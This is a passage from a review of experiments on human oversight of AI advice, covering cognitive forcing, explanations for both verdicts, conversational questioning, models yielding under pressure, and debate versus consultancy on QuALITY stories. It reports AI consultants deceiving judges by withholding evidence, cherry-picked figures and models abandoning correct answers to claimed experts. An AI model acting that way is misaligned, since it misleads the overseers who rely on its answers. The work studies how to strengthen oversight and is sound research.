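Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people accepted about 72% of its right suggestions with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 points to 19, so people got better at telling them apart. But they also rejected more right suggestions, and because these were three times as common as wrong ones, the extra rejections cancelled most of the gain in accuracy from rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe forcing as reducing reliance on right suggestions.

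Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost on meals where the AI's suggestions were wrong, so they still did much worse than if they had never seen those suggestions. When Buçinca and colleagues counted both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance fell less, from 30% to 26%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes such designs as often frustrating or cumbersome to users. But the average ratings suggest a milder dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but neither difference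 was statistically significant.

People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Differences between people, as well as between designs, could explain this, because a trusting person will probably accept more advice in any design. Buçinca and colleagues also found that, when they counted both parts of the decision, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. When they counted only the choice of ingredient, both groups benefited about equally.

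Having people choose before they see the AI's suggestion is also a common way to measure reliance, but it may reduce the overreliance that researchers are trying to measure. People who use AI in everyday life can skip that first choice, so they may be more likely than participants in these experiments to accept the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations for both verdicts

Another way to make people think is to show them a case for each answer and let them choose. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowd workers, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group got only the claims. The other four groups each got one kind of help: ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, both, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

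ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. People were right on 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with one explanation. Reading the explanation took them about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. But with the explanation, their accuracy depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap in agreement with its right and wrong verdicts |
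|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

The last column is the share of ChatGPT's right verdicts that people agreed with, minus the share of its wrong verdicts that they agreed with. The first two groups and the group with explanations for both verdicts were not told which verdict ChatGPT had reached, so for them agreement means only that their answers matched its verdicts. The 10-point gap in the group without any help suggests that the claims ChatGPT got wrong were harder for people too.

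When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it included quotations, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

Explanations for both verdicts cut wrong acceptances from 65% to 44%, but raised wrong rejections from 13% to 27%. At these error rates, the second explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. If the AI were right 50% of the time, as is usual in consultancy, accuracy would rise from 61% to 64.5%. At ChatGPT's actual rate of 78%, it would fall by about six points.

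Another difference from the maze paths is that readers often could not tell which of the two explanations was true. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's explanation for answering "true" repeated that he was third, and its explanation for answering "false" ranked him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, but readers who did not have the passages could only choose the explanation that sounded better. When people saw two explanations, about 42% of the reasons they gave for their decisions compared how convincing the two sides were.

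Another 27% of the reasons relied on both explanations pointing to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes refused to argue for its assigned side, or contradicted itself when it did argue for it. When people rejected a single wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave cited a contradiction within it. In one case, the AI called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. The explanations came from GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes and defend a false answer more smoothly, so readers could lose these clues.

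People were less confident with one or two explanations than with the Wikipedia passages, whether or not their judgments were right, so the results do not support the idea that explanations raise confidence more than evidence does. Evidence can make people more accurate, but people with any of these aids were still quite confident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

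### Evidence within reach

The passages helped people most in telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but the ranking is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. Adding an explanation to the passages had no clear further benefit. The same was true in the more recent fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where people could open the evidence beside the explanation.

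In that experiment, people who read an explanation of the verdict used 39% of the AI's wrong verdicts. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had both passages and an explanation used 57%. Warren and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to notice when explanations quote the evidence and show how it bears on the verdict. But their participants also had only two documents to read, so checking took less work, and the option to do more research made it easier to reject the AI's answer. Because of these differences, the lower figure can't be attributed to the explanations alone.

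In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less. The researchers hid the sources' names, and some people judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. An AI could exploit this by choosing accurate-looking figures that support a false answer, and the researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try a supposed AI health assistant that gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants saw a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click to continue, an optional verification button, or none of these. They trusted the more conversational assistant more. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that this happened even with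 absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

A warning alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information. Nearly half of participants did so when they had the option. They may already have been more sceptical than those who didn't click, so comparing the two groups could overstate the button's effect. Still, the result fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort, since the button makes it easier to reach evidence that a warning leaves people to find themselves.

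As with the film questions, the advice was always wrong, so the experiment cannot measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Verification reduced belief in false information, but it might also make people reject good medical advice.

### Questions and devil's advocates

An AI can also leave the last step of the reasoning to the reader. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got an explanation of why the reasoning did or did not hold. Others got the same kind of information phrased as a question about whether the conclusion followed from the reason. People who got questions recognised logically flawed statements better than those who got explanations or no feedback.

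This experiment resembles the ones in which people had to explain how a device worked, because the reader has to supply the missing step and may find that there isn't one. It is good evidence that questions can help people use correct information. But the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept wrong answers or whether a bad question could talk them out of right ones. A question can also mislead, for instance by pointing to a harmless gap in a sound argument.

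In groups, an AI can play devil's advocate by objecting to what another AI recommends or to what most members think. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) compared these two targets and tested versions that could and could not respond to the group. It found some evidence that groups relied on the recommending AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged that AI's recommendation. Groups usually didn't feel that the devil's advocate added much work, which makes this approach more attractive than cognitive forcing designs that people dislike.

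Like an opponent in a debate, a devil's advocate that always objects helps a group tell correct recommendations from wrong ones only if the group finds its objections to the wrong ones more convincing.

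## Experiments in which people question or contradict the AI

Overseers can also question an AI themselves, rather than have a devil's advocate object on their behalf. They can ask the AI for its reasons, look for inconsistencies in its replies, or tell it that it is wrong. Conversation should help more than a written explanation, because people can ask about the step they doubt. But they need some idea of which step to doubt, and the AI that replies is usually the one whose answer they are checking.

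### Asking an AI about loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversation with other ways of explaining an AI's advice ("XAI" means explainable AI). In the study, 306 people each assessed ten loan applications, using eleven facts such as the applicant's income, the size of the loan and any credit history. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. In a pilot, people without AI were right about 60% of the time.

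All five groups saw the prediction, but they differed in how they could explore the reasons for it, if at all. One group got no explanation. Another could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including a ranking of the facts that mattered most and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot by picking questions from a menu. In one of these groups, the chatbot also drew attention to the facts people had relied on in their first answer, so that they might compare the AI's reasoning with their own. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and wrote up the results. He and colleagues added this group after preregistering the experiment.

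| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with steering | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement rate | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
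| Accepted right predictions (calculated) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Accepted wrong predictions (calculated) | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI significantly more often, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All five groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's prediction, which would have made them 70% accurate.

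The most striking change came when the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer. People kept their answer a little over half the time when they saw only the prediction, but about one time in nine after talking to the GPT-4 chatbot, significantly less often than even the dashboard group. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so each person's score depends on at most three cases, but each average covers about 60 people.

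The acceptance rates in the table can be calculated from accuracy and agreement because the AI was right on exactly 70% of the applications. People who saw only the prediction accepted right predictions about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 3 points or less with the dashboard and the scripted chats, and people using the GPT-4 chat accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Rounding alone could change each gap by two or three points, so the exact order of the groups means little. But no group was good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and the results show no sign that questioning the AI helped.

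The GPT-4 group agreed with the AI 15 points more often than the group that saw only the prediction. Accuracy rose by only 1 point, whereas it would have risen by 6 if the extra agreement had been equal for right and wrong predictions. The choice of applications may have made errors unusually hard to spot, because the AI was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions.

People with the GPT-4 chatbot took nearly three times as long as those with no explanation, though the researchers required everyone who had explanations to look at two or more kinds. The 61 people in the GPT-4 group sent 1,946 messages, or about three per application. Around 40% of these used questions that the chatbot had suggested. Others were greetings, or requests for the chatbot's opinion on whether the applicant was creditworthy, and asking for that opinion does little to check it.

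Even good questions could reveal only a limited amount, because the tools described how the AI had reached its prediction. Someone might learn that credit history had mattered most, but not whether this applicant was an exception. In Fok and Weld's terms, the explanations did not let people verify the answer.

He and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each decision. Confidence generally rose after people saw the AI's advice, including in the group that got no explanation. People who could chat were slightly more confident on average, but the differences between groups were not significant. In this experiment, conversation therefore had a clearer effect on agreement than on confidence. In the GPT-4 group, confidence in final decisions rose over the first applications and later fell. The researchers suggest that people became overconfident in the AI and then corrected themselves,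 but tiredness after an hour of loan applications may also explain the fall.

### Whether people only thought they understood

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent conversation may have made people feel that they understood the AI's prediction better than they did. This is an inference, because they did not ask participants to explain a prediction and then rate their understanding again, which is how Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion.

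Some of the evidence fits. The researchers compared the facts that each participant considered most important with those that had most influenced the AI, and the match was worst in the GPT-4 group. Yet this group found the explanations about as clear and useful as the other groups did. Participants who rated the explanations higher, or thought they understood the system better, were also less likely to stick with their own right answers.

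However, people who are generally trusting may both rate explanations highly and follow advice without overestimating how much they understand. He and colleagues found that people with a greater tendency to trust technology did both. A false sense of understanding also cannot easily explain why people whose priorities really did match the AI's kept fewer of their own right answers too, because these people understood the AI relatively well. They were more accurate overall, but they agreed with the AI much more often.

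Perhaps people were swayed because they heard many reasons why the AI's answer might be right. That would fit Koehler's account, in which treating a claim as true makes alternatives harder to see. An experiment could separate these possibilities by having some people explain the AI's prediction in their own words before making a final decision. If an illusion is to blame, trying to explain the prediction should expose it and make people more willing to keep their own answers.

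### Long conversations and wrong answers

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues let people question an imperfect language model while answering hard multiple-choice questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). People with the model did better than either people or the model alone on both MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test about long stories. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues suggested had helped.

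In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the transcripts and counted the messages people had sent. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. People who had restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

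The link between longer conversations and wrong answers does not show that the conversations did any harm, because hard questions could produce both. People who already know an answer have little reason to ask about it, while people who don't know may keep asking and still get it wrong. To find out whether talking longer makes people less accurate, researchers would have to randomly vary the length of conversations about the same questions.

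Recchia and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the pattern. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, which gives them 47.5% alone. An AI is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person copies the AI only when they don't know, their accuracy is

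$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.65 = 75.5\%.$$

This beats both of them by more than ten points, although the person has not found any flaw in the AI's reasoning. If the AI improves to 95%, the same strategy gives 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points. If the AI already has all of the person's knowledge, the person adds nothing. Good results with a weak AI may therefore be poor evidence of whether people could oversee a strong one.

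The strategy cannot explain the results on the story questions. Participants had only five minutes with each story, too little to read it all, so they could not just know the answers. The number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy on these questions, yet people with the model still did better than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people and the model may have had complementary reading skills.

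### Cross-examining an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then tested conversation on questions that participants probably could not answer from their own knowledge. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

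A tutorial taught participants the methods that had seemed to help in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. They could ask about specific facts or turn each option into a separate true-or-false question. They could also restart the conversation and ask again, because the model tended not to contradict what it had already said. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and could not consult outside sources.

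People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but copying the model's direct answers would have given them a significantly better 75%. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Someone who started out 50% confident in that answer and shifted by the average amount would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. So the conversations helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average still made them more confident in the wrong ones.

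The model's direct answer was wrong once for each participant, and in 72 of these 192 cases the participant still ended up with the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read those conversations to see why:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person found contradictions, or worked out the answer from what the model told them | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
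| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |
| The person broke the rules and consulted an outside source | 1 |

By this count, skilled questioners corrected about one in five of the model's errors, an achievement for people who knew little about the subject. But they relied heavily on the model contradicting itself. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the method may fail with a model that is consistently wrong or hides its errors well.

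Half of the participants saw the model's arguments for both answers before asking questions. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but did not improve significantly more. They moved less towards the model's answer overall, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations for both verdicts.

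The people who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. Some versions of the score run from 0 to 2, so these figures are best compared only with each other. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not seen the arguments were more confident in a model that was right three times out of four, which improved their scores. This advantage could disappear with a less accurate model. A format can therefore help people catch an AI's errors and still make their stated probabilities worse.

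The researchers offered participants a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions by imitating their way of questioning. The offer made no significant difference, and nobody earned the bonus. One person came close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. This person held long exchanges that led the model to reconsider its answers, so the gain may have come from giving the model more reasoning steps rather than from any special skill in judging what it said.

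### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People have little chance to check a legal or medical claim in seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks for at least $17.50 per question. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave their probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final rating. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

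Half of the freelancers also got six questions from GPT-4 that they might research to check its answer. For a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for instance, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the verbs that differed between the two options. This is appealing because an AI that can identify where its answer might be wrong could point an overseer there.

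The suggestions did not make people more accurate. Those who got them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, whom the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and more freedom over how long to spend. Part of the problem was the quality of the suggestions. Experts reviewed those for the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

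More worryingly, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but on average it still left them further from correcting the AI's mistakes.

Participants' accounts help to explain this. The published version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes several people who became surer of a wrong answer because they found nothing that contradicted it. One, who struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Another checked GPT-4's suggested questions one by one and found that the results matched its answer.

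Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if searches often turn up contradictions in wrong answers. Suppose a non-expert finds an apparent contradiction in 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If they start out 75% confident that an answer is right, their confidence should rise to only 78% when they find nothing and drop to 43% when they find a contradiction. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 71%.

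A search that people interpret correctly may raise their confidence in some wrong answers, but it should not raise their average confidence in wrong answers. The freelancers' average rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to unsuccessful searches, or counted support for some detail as support for the whole answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A small part of the rise might have come from rating the answers a third time, which can't be ruled out because no group rated them again without doing research.

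Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had GPT-4's help, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The scores of the people who had seen GPT-4's answers clustered around its own 75%, as one would expect if most of them followed it on nearly every question. The AI's answers may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, but this evidence is only suggestive because the group without AI answers had just ten people, who were not randomly assigned.

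Recchia and colleagues call this set-up open consultancy, because the AI chooses which answer to argue for. It is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy, because the AI's own choice is usually right. They knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which another oversight method had beaten it. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

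### When the AI backs down

People in these experiments mostly asked questions. When an overseer disputes an answer instead, the AI's reply is useful only if the AI gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

Recent tests suggest that language models often give up right answers too. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models got 90% of neutral questions right. The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right, by disagreeing, posing as an expert and citing made-up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026).

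Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that all 15 models gave up a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection, but that the report does not give results for each model. Illingworth therefore tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of them changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. ChatGPT eventually stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four times after being told it was talking to a climate scientist.

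This was a small, informal test, and ChatGPT was the free version. But it suggests that current models differ a good deal, so an overseer who has learned how one model reacts to objections may misread another. It also suggests that some models respond to who seems to be objecting as well as to what the person says, so an overseer who claims expertise could win an argument without good reasons.

The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven older models in longer conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse false statements that the researchers kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven accepted false statements more readily on obscure topics, where an overseer is least able to notice the error. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting a false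 statement, so the answer a user was left with could depend on when they stopped asking.

The same study found that four of the models corrected all of their errors when they got a second chance. On questions with two options, a model that changed every answer when asked to reconsider would also correct all of its errors, so this result is informative only alongside the share of right answers that the same models would give up under the same prompt.

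Suppose a person is right on 60% of questions with two possible answers, an AI is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 45, and the AI is right on 30 of those and the person on 15. The person objects every time they disagree, then accepts the AI's final answer.

| | AI gives up a third of its right answers and nine-tenths of its wrong ones | AI gives up a third of both |
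|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy from accepting the AI's first answer | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that the person is right when the AI backs down | 57% | 33% |
| Chance that the AI is right when it stands firm | 93% | 67% |

In the first case, objecting helps the person and the AI do better together than either could alone. In the second, the AI's reaction contains no information, and the person would have done better not to object. With these numbers, the AI is right in twice as many of their disagreements as the person is, so objecting helps only if the AI is more than twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. The more accurate the AI is, the more selectively it has to concede for objecting to help.

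The second case can also make the person overconfident. The AI backs down on 15 questions, and the person is wrong on ten of them. Each time, the person hears a capable AI abandon its own answer for theirs, and may reasonably take this as a second opinion. But if the AI backed down only because the person objected, its agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

The tests by UNESCO and University College London, by Illingworth, and by the University of Arizona all measured what models said, not whether people made better decisions after objecting. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to measuring this, because participants could challenge the model before giving their own answers. But it did not separate objections from other questions, so it cannot show which exposed the model's mistakes.

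Their advice to restart the conversation may still help with a model that yields too easily. They gave it because GPT-3.5 tended to defend what it had already said, but a new conversation also removes any trace of the user's opinion. Barnes and Christiano's method of questioning a fresh copy of a debater relies on a similar idea. If an AI gives a different answer when asked the same question neutrally in a new conversation, the overseer has a reason for doubt that did not come from their own objection. But an AI that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

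## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Someone questioning an AI on their own has to think of the objections, whereas in a debate an opposing debater raises them. To test whether this helps, experimenters need questions that the debaters can answer but the judge cannot.

Several teams took their questions from QuALITY, the multiple-choice reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. Most of its texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters can read the whole story, but in the strictest version of the design, the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the excerpts they quote. Fiction works well for this because general knowledge doesn't help the judge work out what a character in an obscure old story wanted or did.

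The experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their AI debaters are several generations behind today's models. The experiments still matter because they were the first to systematically measure how accurately people judge such debates. Some also used skilled human debaters, and those results go out of date more slowly.

### Short debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the earliest of these experiments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for a right or wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as support. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents if the answer was wrong. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the story. Some had nothing else, some also got the excerpts for both answers,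 and some got the excerpts and the arguments.

Excerpts from the story helped judges, but adding arguments brought no further benefit. Judges with only the story were right on 62.5% to 70.2% of questions, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. With excerpts as well, they were right on 72.3% to 74.0%, and with both excerpts and arguments on 67.7% to 71.7%. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding the arguments too misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although arguments for right answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones.

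These writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. Parrish and colleagues therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the 16 most accurate of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, and let them abstain. At first, judges could expect to earn more by abstaining only when they were less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, and several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75%.

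| After the rebuttals | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Excerpts, arguments and rebuttals, 60% threshold | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Excerpts only, 75% threshold | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Excerpts, arguments and rebuttals, 75% threshold | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy at either threshold. At the lower threshold, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right, though this difference was not significant either.

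### Debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that everyone given unlimited time had got right.

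Each debate began with the judge giving a probability for each answer, nearly always close to 50%. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge saw neither statement until both were finished, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write. The judge could then comment or ask questions and update the probabilities, and the debaters replied in turn. After each round, the judge decided whether to continue.

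Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge saw these highlighted and knew they were word for word from the story, so debaters could not misquote the story, though they could still misinterpret it. Consultancy worked the same way, except that the single consultant had twice as much space per speech.

The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

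where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the length penalty, a judge who answers 50% scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. Judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. Someone who is 90% sure can expect −0.47 by stopping, or −0.40 if another round makes them 92% sure. That gain of 0.07 is worth the penalty of 0.05. But the score only affected a judge's place on a leaderboard, since the researchers paid everyone by the hour.

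Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even someone with the full story would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. Participants had been debating for months before the researchers introduced consultancy, and that extra practice with debate may have widened the gap a little.

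Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right less often when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%), perhaps because it lied clumsily. Overall, judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 80% of consultancies with it, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 2% to 3% in debates and consultancies between people.

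### Debates between AI systems

A few months later, AI debaters did better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, without access to the story, picked the version it rated most persuasive. Debates and consultancies had three rounds and at most 900 words. Software compared every quote with the story and marked whether it matched.

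The main experiment had 21 human judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Each judge could question the debaters in some debates and only read others in finished form, but accuracy was the same for both. In successive experiments with different questions, prompts and word limits, accuracy in finished debates ranged from 86% to 92%.

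Debate therefore beat consultancy by ten points in this study, as it had with human debaters. The consultancy results were close to those with GPT-4 (78% and 80%), so the improvement over GPT-4 seems to have come from better debates rather than more deceptive consultants. The comparison is rough, though, because the questions and judges were different.

Judges with a correct consultant did about as well as in debates, so their accuracy with an incorrect one must have been about two-thirds. Both teams read the cases that judges got wrong and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per case.

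| Cause of the mistake | Human debates | Human consultancies | AI debates | AI consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer used the evidence badly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a misleading consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| The judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |

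When a consultant offers no evidence against their own answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. A judge who cannot read the story has no good way to tell which. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that the other debater left out.

The mistakes in debates look easier to reduce. In a third of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could answer the new reasoning. Requiring one more round would prevent this. Michael and colleagues also expect better debaters to present the evidence for right answers more effectively. But debaters arguing for wrong answers would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

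Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters lead to better verdicts, mostly with AI judges. They ranked 20 AI debaters by how often each won, regardless of which answer it defended. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended right answers than wrong ones, so judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but that result is less secure because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, as Michael noted in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When Michael's group repeated the test with a better-calibrated AI judge, accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill.

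There is less evidence from human judges. As the theory predicts, people judged debates less accurately when copies of Claude 2.1 or copies of GPT-3.5 argued with each other than when copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, did. But accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models, even though AI judges had found one much more persuasive than the other. A model's persuasiveness to AI judges may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it persuades people.

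### Too sure in one study, not sure enough in the other

Debate also improved calibration in both studies. Michael and colleagues found an average gap of 11 points between judges' final confidence and their accuracy in human debates, compared with 17 in human consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges had lower (better) Brier scores after debate than after consultancy. But the remaining errors seem to go in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, while Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. Only 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence after human debates were right.

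The reported figures show how underconfident the judges were. In finished debates, they were at least 75% sure of about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Since overall accuracy was 88%, about 77% of the remaining verdicts must have been right, although the judges were less than 75% sure of them.

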